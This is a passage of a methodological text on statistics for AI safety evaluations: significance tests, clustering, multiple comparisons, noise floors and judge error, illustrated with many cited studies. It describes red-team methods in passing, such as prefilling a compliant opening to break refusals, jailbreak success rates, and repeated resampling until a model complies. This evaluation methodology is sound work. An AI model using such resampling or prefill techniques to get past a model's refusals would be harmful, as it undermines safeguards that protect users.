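Pearson's test of two rates is the right choice when the question concerns a single prompt, sent many times to each of two models with fresh random sampling each time. The responses are then independent, and those from one model are not paired with those from the other. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) have data of this form in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, where they compare models that they trained on different sets of ethical principles. The comparison has ten cells, each with 240 generations of one prompt, and they use a chi-squared test within each cell. For the overall comparison, they use a paired t test on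 the ten pairs of rates. This test treats each prompt as one observation, giving ten in total, whereas a chi-squared test on the pooled generations would use 2,400 observations.

Sampling one prompt many times can give strong evidence about that prompt but little about others. In *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which tests how models respond to vulnerable users, Claude, GPT and Grok together gave 300 responses to each of three scenarios. In one scenario, each model's responses all got the same yes-or-no label, but the label differed between models. This gave a chi-squared value of 300, the largest possible with 300 responses. Another 300 responses with the same pattern would double the value without showing how the models behave in a fourth scenario.

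Treating repeats as new prompts can make weak evidence look strong. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026) compared two ways of scheduling the actions of a program that probes computer systems for security holes, using four target systems with three random seeds each. The new method repeated fewer actions in all nine pairs that were not tied. The exact test, which treats each pair as a coin toss, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.002. But on some targets the three seeds produced identical results, and counting each target once raises the p-value to 0.125. The paper reports both figures and concludes that later studies should use the target as the unit of analysis.

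The same problem can arise when several models attempt the same tasks. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) ran 15 agent configurations on a shared set of tasks, with and without a correction. Of 360 pairs, 52 changed from success to failure and 20 from failure to success. McNemar's test would give a statistic of 14.2, but the paper does not use the test because the pairs share tasks. This caution is justified because three tasks account for 19 of the 52 changes to failure and none of the changes to success. Without those tasks, the counts would be 33 and 20, and the statistic would be 3.2, below the threshold.

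One remedy is to combine the responses to each prompt before testing. For each prompt, the analyst subtracts the number of flips to safe from the number of flips to unsafe. If the prompts have equal numbers of responses and *D* is this difference, the statistic becomes

χ² = (sum of *D*)²/(sum of *D*²)

With one response per prompt, this is McNemar's formula. Suppose instead that there are ten responses to each prompt, and that all ten flip to unsafe on two prompts and none flip on the others. McNemar's test counts 20 flips and gives 20²/20 = 20. The version that combines responses gives 20²/(10² + 10²) = 2, the same as for two single flips. (With so few affected prompts the exact test would be better, but the contrast would be similar.)

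By this formula, clustering can divide the McNemar value for judges A and B by at most 40, because no prompt has more than 40 responses. The value would then be at least 453/40 = 11.3, still well above the threshold. The judges' unsafe rates therefore differ, although the published table doesn't have enough detail to calculate an exact p-value.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of analysis in *Workerville*. They gave six models the same 210 workplace tasks and varied the supervisor's messages, the behaviour of other agents and the model's stored memories. Over 1,026 pairs of verdicts, the rate of unauthorised disclosure was 4.3% when the supervisor urged caution and 51.1% when the supervisor pressed the agent to skip safeguards. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats six models' results on the same task as six separate observations. In a second analysis,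 Luo and colleagues therefore averaged the differences within each task and counted each task as one observation. Conditions with one negative influence raised disclosure by 21.1 percentage points over the neutral condition (95% interval 16.7 to 25.5), and the rate rose in 81% of the tasks where it changed.

The other remedy is to resample whole prompts, as described for percentage agreement, and recompute the net change each time. This also produces an interval, and it works with unequal numbers of responses. *ReplayLens* (2026), a study of how AI agents use the results of experiments, combines the two remedies by averaging two repeats within each task and then resampling tasks 10,000 times.

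### Many tests at once

An evaluator who tests ten harm categories separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. Del Pinal and colleagues did not correct for this in their ten within-cell tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests and a threshold of 0.05, each test needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m* for *m* tests, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that fails. For the four medical judges, the exact p-values are 0.0003, 0.004, 0.035 and 0.18, against thresholds of 0.0125, 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. GPT-5.5 and Opus remain significant, but Gemini, which was significant on its own, does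 not.

A corrected p-value can seem to contradict an uncorrected confidence interval. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* measured how translating one part of a harmful request affected refusals. With the second judge's labels, refusals fell by 8.8 points, and the 95% interval, 3.3 to 14.8, excluded zero. But this was one of 58 tests, and Holm's correction raised the p-value to 0.059. The results seem to conflict because the interval was not corrected for the other 57 tests.

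Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, illustrate the problems that can arise when a study has both repeats and multiple tests. They used language models to label words in the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder. Each of five random seeds selected 11 of the same 16 transcripts for testing. They pooled the results across seeds to gain statistical power, although each transcript would appear in three or four of the five test sets on average. Two of 15 comparisons were significant before the Bonferroni correction, and none were after it. They then called two prompting methods "functionally equivalent" when the difference between them was not significant, but a McNemar test can't establish equivalence.

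Correction also makes real changes harder to detect, which is a serious problem when missing a rise in unsafe answers is worse than raising a false alarm. The simplest way to limit this problem is to name a few main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

Another option is to combine the categories into one test. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to do this across benchmarks:

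- Pooling adds up the flips in each direction and applies McNemar's test once. In their simulations it was best when every benchmark had got slightly worse.
- The "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss and simulates how strong the strongest sign would be by chance. It was best when only one benchmark was affected.
- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the separate p-values and multiplies the total by −2, which gives another chi-squared statistic. Its results were between the other two.

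For one 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the other two methods gave about 0.013. Most of the signal came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where 17 answers changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. A safety change could be just as narrow, for instance if a model became more willing to help with cyberattacks but nothing else. An evaluator concerned about this should include a test like max drop, because pooling can hide a change in a single category.

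### The size of the difference

A chi-squared value depends on the size of a difference and the amount of data. If judges A and B had labelled 350 responses with the same percentages in each cell, the net change would still be 2.7 points, but McNemar's value would be 4.5 instead of 453. With 290 responses, it would be 3.75 and no longer significant.

Larsen's comparison of sampling temperatures shows the same thing with the Friedman test, which ranks several conditions within each prompt. The chi-squared value was 397, but Kendall's W, which rescales the Friedman statistic to run from 0 to 1, was only 0.038. The average share of responses that matched their prompt's most common verdict fell from 0.977 at the lowest temperature to 0.942 at the highest.

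Cramér's V rescales Pearson's statistic in a similar way. For a two-by-two table it is √(χ²/*n*), where *n* is the table's total count. Its meaning still depends on which table it comes from. A higher V means that the verdicts are more strongly associated if it comes from the paired table, but that the rates are further apart if it comes from the table of two rates. For judges A and B, the paired table gives 0.56 and the table of rates gives 0.05. The V from the table of rates is also the correlation behind the "variance explained" in the discussion of Cohen's d, so it is tiny for rare harms for the same reason.

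The net change with an interval shows the size, direction and precision of a difference. For paired verdicts, the standard error of the net change is √((flip rate − net change²)/*n*). For judges A and B, the 95% interval is 2.5 to 3.0 points if the responses are treated as independent, and 1.2 to 4.3 points in the worst case of clustering by prompt. Reporting *b* and *c* as well lets readers run McNemar's test.

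*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports differences this way, with intervals from resampling items. On the BBQ bias questions, accuracy was 2.2 points higher through the API than through the chat interface (interval 1.3 to 3.1). The paper also lists the gap for each system. Most systems did better through the API, one of them by 4.6 points, but another did 2.5 points better through the chat interface.

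## How often do verdicts change when nothing has been changed?

Two runs of the same configuration usually give different verdicts on some prompts, and the share of prompts on which they differ is the noise floor. Measured noise floors for safety verdicts range from zero to about 21%, depending on the model, the prompts, the temperature and the computer. The flip rate between two different configurations is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how many verdicts would have flipped anyway.

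### Why repeated runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At a temperature above zero, the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal in one run and a compliant answer in the next. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the draws, makes them repeatable. However, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed doesn't control differences in the arithmetic.

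Those differences arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but adding 0.1 to (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic, may add numbers in a different order when a batch holds one request than when it holds many. An identical batch gives an identical output every time, but batch size on a shared server depends on how many other people are using it, so one user's answers can vary even at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs also matter, and that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models. An early rounding difference can change everything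 such a model writes afterwards.

When a response's text changes between runs, its verdict usually stays the same. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests models on encoded prompts, only 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical between runs, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. Nearly as many verdicts flipped in one direction as in the other.

The judge is the third source of variation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, the same 774 inputs eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the inputs, and a single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. Smaller judges can be much less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1-mini only from 13.9% to 7.9%. (A judge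 can also be consistently wrong, which repetition won't reveal.)

Repeating only the judging step does not measure how much the responses vary between runs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same four model files twice on 200 prompts with greedy decoding. In the first run, one retrained model gave 20 unsafe responses and the baseline gave 14. In the second, the retrained model looked safer than the baseline. Judging the second run's saved responses five times and taking the majority verdict did not change that result, because the responses had changed between runs. For its main analysis, the paper generated eight responses to each prompt.

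### Seeds and temperature

The flip rates of 18% to 28% quoted earlier for Larsen's four models (7 to 12 billion parameters) cover all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, so they include the effects of both temperature and repetition. Results at a single temperature are closer to a noise floor. Judge B labelled the responses of all four models, and 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label across the five runs at temperature zero.

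The share of prompts that get both verdicts across five runs overstates the flip rate between two runs. If a prompt gets an unsafe verdict 10% of the time, two runs disagree about it with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, but five runs include both verdicts with probability 1 − 0.1⁵ − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Larsen's figures are detailed enough to recover the two-run rate almost exactly. Five runs make ten pairs. If one label differs from the other four, four of the ten pairs disagree, and if the labels split three to two, six do. In both cases the share of disagreeing pairs is 0.2 plus the share of responses outside the most common label. Averaged over all prompts, this gives

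two-run flip rate ≈ (five-run rate)/5 + (1 − average share of responses with the most common label)

For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, the five-run rate is 5.1% and the average share is 0.985, so the two-run rate is about 0.010 + 0.015 = 0.025, or 2.5%. Some prompts receive all three labels, which can make the true value slightly higher, so the table gives a range.

| Model | Temperature 0: any change in five runs | Temperature 0: two runs disagree | Temperature 1: any change in five runs | Temperature 1: two runs disagree |
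|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 2.4–2.6% | 12.6% | 6.1–6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 2.5–2.8% | 23.6% | 12.1–13.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 4.6–5.1% | 22.8% | 11.4–12.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 5.7–6.2% | 18.4% | 9.2–10.1% |

The share of prompts on which two runs disagree is about half the share whose verdict changes at least once across five runs. An evaluator who used the five-run figure as the noise floor for comparing two runs would therefore dismiss real differences as noise. Merging the three labels into two lowers the share of prompts whose verdict changes. Averaged over all 20 settings, it falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe and to 11.4% if they count as safe.

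Some of the variation at temperature zero comes from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Larsen isolated the judge's effect by selecting prompts whose five greedy responses were identical, so only the judge could have changed the label. The label changed for one of Llama 3.1 8B's 643 such prompts and nine of Qwen 2.5 7B's 154. The judge therefore caused at least nine of the 81 changes in Qwen's greedy runs. If it was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other prompts, it would have changed the label for about 51 of the 876 prompts even if the responses had not varied, which would explain most of the 81 changes. The same estimate for Llama is one or two of about 45 changes. These estimates are rough, since responses that vary in wording may be harder to label.

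*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, and a panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses. At temperature 1, the paper's measure of decision instability reached 53.0%, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

The 53.0% is probably not a noise floor in the sense used here. Even if every verdict were a coin toss, two independent runs of one configuration would disagree on half the prompts on average. A higher figure suggests that it counts changes across more than two runs, or between temperatures. Prasad and Pal found that compression was less of a problem. The 4-bit version kept or lowered the attack success rate for seven of the nine models, although the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0% for the weakest, SmolLM3-3B. Combining compression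 with high temperature was not systematically worse than the sum of their separate effects.

### Batching at temperature zero

Kadadekar's four batching studies use greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling. In the first, three small models answered safety prompts under different batch conditions, with knowledge and reasoning questions as a control. Automated scoring found changes in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the capability results, which made refusals look unusually fragile. But the manual review of 63 apparent flips, described earlier, lowered the safety figure to about 0.16%, almost the same as the capability figure. One person did the review, so the corrected estimate is also uncertain.

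The second study, with 15 models, also found that refusals were not especially likely to flip. Safety results flipped 0.94 times as often as capability results. Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict which models flipped more often.

The flips did not consistently go in one direction. Across the 15 models, 159 responses changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In the third study, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of the 31 flips were towards unsafe answers. That study found no overall effect, but it could only have detected one of 4.7 points or more. Kadadekar could also confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, so the result is weak evidence that the other requests have no effect.

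In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause directly by rerunning 55 items that had flipped before. The items ran on the same server software, once with its standard kernels and once with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the standard kernels, 22 of the 55 flipped. With the batch-invariant kernels, none flipped and no response changed in wording. Because the items were chosen for having flipped before, 22 of 55 is not an estimate of the flip rate on ordinary prompts. The test also covered only one version of one server program on one type of GPU. Still, it shows that evaluators who run their own servers can sometimes eliminate this source of noise, though people who use a model through a commercial API usually can't choose the kernels.

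### Subtracting the noise floor

Suppose an evaluator compares configurations A and B and finds that 12% of verdicts differ. To tell how much of that difference the configuration change caused, the evaluator has to know how often verdicts differ between repeated runs of each configuration.

Let *p* be the probability that a given prompt gets an unsafe verdict in configuration A, and *q* the probability in B. These probabilities cover everything that varies between runs, including the judge. If the runs are independent:

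1. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), since either run can be the unsafe one.
2. Two runs of B disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).
3. The average of these is *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².
4. A run of A and a run of B disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.
5. Subtracting the third line from the fourth leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, which is (*p* − *q*)².

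Averaging over all prompts gives

flip rate between A and B − average noise floor of A and B = mean of (*p* − *q*)²

The right-hand side is zero only if every prompt has the same unsafe probability in both configurations. Squaring removes the sign of each change, so opposite changes can't cancel the way they do in the net change.

An invented set of 100 prompts shows how this works.

| Prompts | *p* | *q* | Expected flips, A twice | Expected flips, B twice | Expected flips, A against B |
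|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that both always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 borderline, unchanged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 borderline, slightly less safe | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 that only A refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **7.4** | **7.4** | **12.6** |

The two configurations are expected to disagree on 12.6 prompts, but 7.4 of those flips would occur if the evaluator ran either configuration twice. The change accounts for the remaining 5.2. Of these, 5 come from the prompts that only A refuses, and the slight shift in the third row adds only 5 × 0.2² = 0.2.

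Because that contribution is so small, the method can miss a small shift in one direction across many prompts. If an update raised the unsafe probability of every prompt from 10% to 16%, the unsafe rate would rise by six points, but the flip rate would exceed the average noise floor by only 0.06², or 0.36 points. The net change detects such a shift far better. The excess over the noise floor is better at detecting large changes to individual prompts, especially when they cancel out in the net change. An evaluator who cares about both kinds of change should report both measures.

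With three or more labels, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the two runs' probabilities for each label. For two labels, this reduces to the formula above.

### Two runs of each configuration

Following this derivation, the evaluator runs each configuration twice with different seeds, producing runs A1, A2, B1 and B2. The noise floor is the average of the flip rates for A1 against A2 and B1 against B2. The flip rate between configurations is the average over the four pairs of one A run and one B run. All four runs need newly generated responses and new labels from the judge.

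For yes-or-no verdicts the calculation comes down to counting two kinds of prompt:

- A prompt counts as +1 if both runs of A agree, both runs of B agree, and A and B differ.
- A prompt counts as −½ if its verdict changed between the two runs of A and also between the two runs of B.
- Every other prompt counts as 0.

The total divided by the number of prompts estimates the mean of (*p* − *q*)², though it can be negative by chance. To get an interval, the analyst resamples whole prompts, as with percentage agreement. In the invented example, about seven prompts would be expected to count as +1, although only five changed completely. The other two would be borderline prompts whose verdicts happened to produce a +1, and the deductions of ½ correct for them on average.

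In the ChatGPT study by Encarnación and colleagues, the two interfaces disagreed 10.3% of the time on SafetyBench questions without web search. Repeats on the same interface disagreed about 6% of the time on average, so the choice of interface accounts for about four of the ten percentage points.

Some evaluators measure the noise floor of only the original configuration, which can mislead them if the new one is more or less noisy. With this floor, the excess for each prompt is (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), which can be negative and is zero when *p* = 0.5, whatever *q* is.

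*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared small chat models with their 4-bit versions on 562 harmful requests. Each response started with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer already filled in, to test how easily refusals break down. With random sampling, two runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B gave different verdicts on 15.1% of the prompts, while an original run and a 4-bit run differed on 18.1%. Kaya reports an excess of 3.0 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 6.8.

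However, the 4-bit version was noisier than the original. Kaya reports that the variance of each prompt's label over three runs averaged 0.075 for the original and 0.103 for the 4-bit version. The flip rate between two runs is twice this variance, so the noise floors are 15.0% and 20.6%, with an average of 17.8%. The excess over that average is only about 0.3 points, so most of the apparent 3.0 points came from the 4-bit version's less stable verdicts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two noise floors were closer, at 18.2% and 20.2%, and the excess over their average is 0.2 points. The intervals extend about four points on either side, so neither result rules out a modest real difference.

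### When reruns are identical

An evaluator who controls the hardware and software can sometimes get a noise floor of zero. Using greedy decoding on a single computer, Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models and got identical text every time. When the noise floor is zero, any flip results from the change being tested, but it doesn't necessarily reflect a change in how safe the model is.

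Kaya compared three models with their 8-bit versions, whose predictions on ordinary text were nearly the same as the originals'. Verdicts flipped on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, yet the rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 points in any model, and every interval for that change included zero. Under greedy decoding, a borderline prompt gets the same verdict on every run, but a tiny change to the model's weights can reverse it. Rerunning the same configuration therefore doesn't reveal this noise.

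A useful baseline is a change that shouldn't affect the verdicts. Kaya uses the 8-bit version as the baseline for the 4-bit one. This takes some judgement, since an 8-bit version could in principle be less safe. Changing the batch size, or the seed at a low temperature, would be a safer choice for evaluators who want exactly the same weights.

The 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B flipped 18.0% and 18.5% of the verdicts, roughly twice as many as the 8-bit versions. Qwen's share of harmful replies rose by 6.2 percentage points, because 68 replies became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful. Llama's share did not change despite a similar flip rate, because 52 replies flipped in each direction.

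### Which prompts flip

A prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe verdict flips between two runs about 2% of the time, and one with a 50% chance flips half the time. So most flips come from prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying.

The same is true of single tokens. If a model gives "I" a probability of 41% as the first word of its reply and "Sure" 40%, a rounding difference could reverse their order and turn a refusal into compliance. If the probabilities are 99% and 0.1%, it almost certainly won't. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied this in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the two highest probabilities, which is 0.02 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. For small alterations, Felicio derives the approximation

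share of token choices that flip ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average size of the shift in the margin)

The formula includes the ½ because only a shift towards the boundary can flip a choice, and at tokens with small margins the alterations reduced the margin about as often as they increased it. Felicio measured tokens, not verdicts, but the formula explains why the same numerical disturbance can flip many choices on one set of prompts and very few on another.

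Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in complete answers. They compared ten models with 50 compressed versions on questions about social bias. Compression changed the answer 10% to 20% of the time when the original model was very uncertain which option to choose, but less than 2% of the time on most datasets when it was confident. When they trained a model to be more uncertain before compressing it, more of its answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes.

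In Larsen's data, the borderline prompts are mostly requests for copyrighted text. On average, 57% of the responses to a copyright prompt received that prompt's most common label, compared with 99% for a self-harm prompt. Larsen suggests that models have had clear training on self-harm but are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. A prompt set with many copyright requests will therefore have a high noise floor, and an evaluator can't use a noise floor measured on different prompts.

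Borderline items also make it harder for developers to reliably list the prompts that fail only on a new version. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged comparison of two models' answers and found that 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed. The comparison measured quality, not safety, and the two models were almost equally good, so the rate is probably higher than usual. Still, developers should rerun the listed prompts several times on both versions before treating any of them as a regression.

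A borderline prompt is a safety problem even if it happens to get a safe verdict in both runs, because a user can ask again. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant answer in the 20 settings. For half of them, the expected number of attempts to get a compliant answer was two or fewer.

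## Can the judge create or hide a difference between runs?

A judge can create a difference between two runs, hide one or reverse its direction if it makes different mistakes on the two configurations' responses. Repeated runs, which measure the noise floor, can't reveal this. For example, a keyword rule that looks for "I cannot help" will miss the refusals of a compressed model that has started to write "Please don't try this" instead, so the measured unsafe rate will rise even though the model is as safe as before.

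### The measurement model

Abbas and colleagues express this as a formula. Applied to unsafe verdicts, it needs the true unsafe rate π, by whatever standard the evaluator wants to apply (usually careful human labelling), and two properties of the judge:

- Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe.
- Specificity (Sp) is the share of truly safe responses that the judge labels safe.

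The difference between two runs then follows in four steps:

1. Truly unsafe responses contribute Se × π to the measured unsafe rate, and truly safe ones contribute false alarms of (1 − Sp)(1 − π).
2. Adding these and collecting the terms in π gives: measured rate = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)π.
3. If Se and Sp are the same in both runs, subtracting the first run from the second gives: measured change = (Se + Sp − 1)(π₂ − π₁).
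4. If they differ, two terms remain:

measured change = (Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)(π₂ − π₁) + (Se₂ − Se₁)π₂ − (Sp₂ − Sp₁)(1 − π₂)

The factor Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random. When J is between 0 and 1, constant error shrinks a real difference but can't create or reverse one. The last two terms can create or reverse a difference, and the table shows an invented example of each.

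| Case | True unsafe rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured unsafe rate | Measured change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk | 10% → 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 12.5% → 20% | +7.5 |
| Created | 10% → 10% | 0.80 | 0.95 → 0.85 | 12.5% → 21.5% | +9 |
| Hidden | 10% → 15% | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.95 | 12.5% → 12.5% | 0 |
| Reversed | 10% → 15% | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.95 | 12.5% → 10.25% | −2.25 |

Specificity matters most when unsafe responses are rare, because any change in it is multiplied by 1 − π₂. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a one-point fall in specificity raises the measured rate by 0.98 points, while a one-point fall in sensitivity lowers it by 0.02 points.

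Even constant error can badly distort a ratio. With the judge from the first row, a tenfold rise in the true rate from 0.1% to 1% would appear as a rise from 5.08% to 5.75%. Constant error can also create flips, though not a net change. If the second run's responses only reword the first run's, the same 10% are unsafe in both runs, and this judge errs independently each time, about 11.8% of the verdicts will flip.

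A judge that is equally accurate on both configurations can still create a false difference between them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe two systems that attackers truly defeat 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures correspond to a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. They also cite a study whose judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

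### Keyword rules and compressed models

Abbas and colleagues looked for this kind of error in their eight small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), running each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Their first keyword detector searched the first 200 characters of each response for 30 phrases such as "I can't". It missed refusals that one model family wrote with curly apostrophes, and refusals that came after a long preamble. A corrected detector accepted both kinds of apostrophe and searched the whole response.

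Two people labelled 90 of the responses to harmful prompts, a sample that deliberately included many of the known failures. The original detector found 33% of the refusals in this sample, and the corrected one found 80%. WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusals and harmful responses separately, judged 86 of the 90 responses and found 95% of the refusals among them.

Abbas and colleagues estimated the true rates by first sorting all 12,480 responses into four groups, based on the verdicts of the corrected detector and a second classifier, Llama Guard. They used the human labels to find the share of refusals and harmful responses in each group. They then weighted these shares by the size of each group at each precision to get the overall rates.

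| Method | Change in refusals at 4 bits (points) | Change in harmful compliance at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected keyword detector | −4.7 | not measured |
| WildGuard | −4.2 | +3.9 |
| Human labels, groups from Llama Guard | −3.6 | +2.6 |
| Human labels, groups from WildGuard | −3.9 | +3.0 |

All the methods show that 4-bit compression reduced refusals. The keyword detector records a 4.7-point rise in non-refusal, but the rise in harmful compliance is only about half to two-thirds as large by the two human-based estimates. Abbas and colleagues attribute 1.1 of the 4.7 points to detector error, meaning responses that people would still call refusals. Another 1.0 point comes from responses that neither refuse nor give harmful help, so an evaluator who treats every non-refusal as harmful would overstate the damage even with a perfect detector.

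Constant detector error rates could only have made the measured fall in refusals smaller, so if the human-based estimate of 3.6 points is right, the detector's pooled error rates must have changed with the precision. That estimate assumes that people would label the same share of each group as refusals at every precision, and the estimate for harmful compliance assumes the same about harmful responses. If the harmful share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits in every group, the rise in harmful compliance would disappear. The labelled sample is far too small to rule this out, since its 95% interval for the shift runs from −23 to +31 points.

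Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, found a clearer and much larger false difference. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 harmful prompts, each after about 2,000 tokens of filler text, first with its full working memory and then with about 70% of that memory removed. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by a keyword rule, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when measured by a trained classifier and from 95.0% to 95.5% when measured by a language-model judge. A person read the 56 responses on which the keyword rule and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of the time the model was still declining to help, but without the stock phrases.

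McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ for the keyword result, which shows that the verdicts changed but not whether they were right. The keyword rule wasn't always misleading. On 200 HarmBench prompts, refusals fell by 4.5 points under both that rule and the classifier.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the responses and the judge model constant and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models answered 400 HarmBench prompts once each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the answers under 12 versions of the instructions. All 12 defined harm in the same way. They differed in whether they told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately and whether they gave it the role of an expert, and each of the four combinations came in three phrasings.

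For DeepSeek V3, the harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a spread of 24.2 points. Rephrasing the judge's prompt alone changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. A version that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave much higher rates than one that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". Most of the disagreement concerned copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category.

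Two runs labelled under different instructions are not comparable, but even using the same instructions for both can create or hide a difference. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both had a harmful rate of 3.9% under one version of the instructions, but rates of 5.2% and 17.7% under another. The difference between the models was therefore either zero or 12.5 points. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was more accurate.

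Zhang's 12 versions may also have differed slightly in meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* addresses this by using only policy rewrites that three annotators unanimously rated as equivalent. Its judges labelled records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, beyond the flips from rerunning it with the same policy. Across all the equivalent rewrites, this excess was 3.5% to 7.6% for three of the four small judges and an insignificant 1.1% for the fourth.

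Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. An evaluator who updates such details between runs could therefore raise the measured unsafe rate by accident. The judges did respond sensibly to real changes in the policy. A more lenient version flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe.

A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no excess flips under equivalent rewrites, which suggests that stronger judges are less sensitive to wording. The paper still rates it "fragile", partly because 31% of its flips came from equivalent rewrites of the policy on clear-cut cases. That rating seems harsh, since rerunning the judge with an unchanged policy flipped at least as many verdicts as rewriting the policy did.

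Any two of the small judges agreed on 63% to 88% of items, but the items on which rewriting flipped their verdicts barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.05 for two pairs of judges. An evaluator therefore can't use one judge to find the items on which another will be unreliable. The low overlap also suggests that a majority vote among several judges would cancel some of the effects of wording, although the paper did not test this.

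### The scoring rule

The rule that turns labels into an unsafe rate is also part of the measuring instrument. Suppose compression changes 8% of a model's responses from refusals to partial answers. The unsafe rate rises by 8 points if partial answers count as unsafe and doesn't change if they count as safe. The gap between the unsafe rates from Larsen's two judges is 2.7 points under one of these rules and 6.6 under the other.

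*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* separates the judges' scores from the rule that turns them into a verdict. Judges score each response from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. A response that condemns burglary and then gives detailed instructions for picking a lock scores 0 and 2, so it is unsafe. An evaluator who stores both scores can apply a new rule to an old run without relabelling it. However, the scores are less reliable than the verdict. When nine people labelled the same 40 responses, reliability was 0.88 for the verdict and 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scores.

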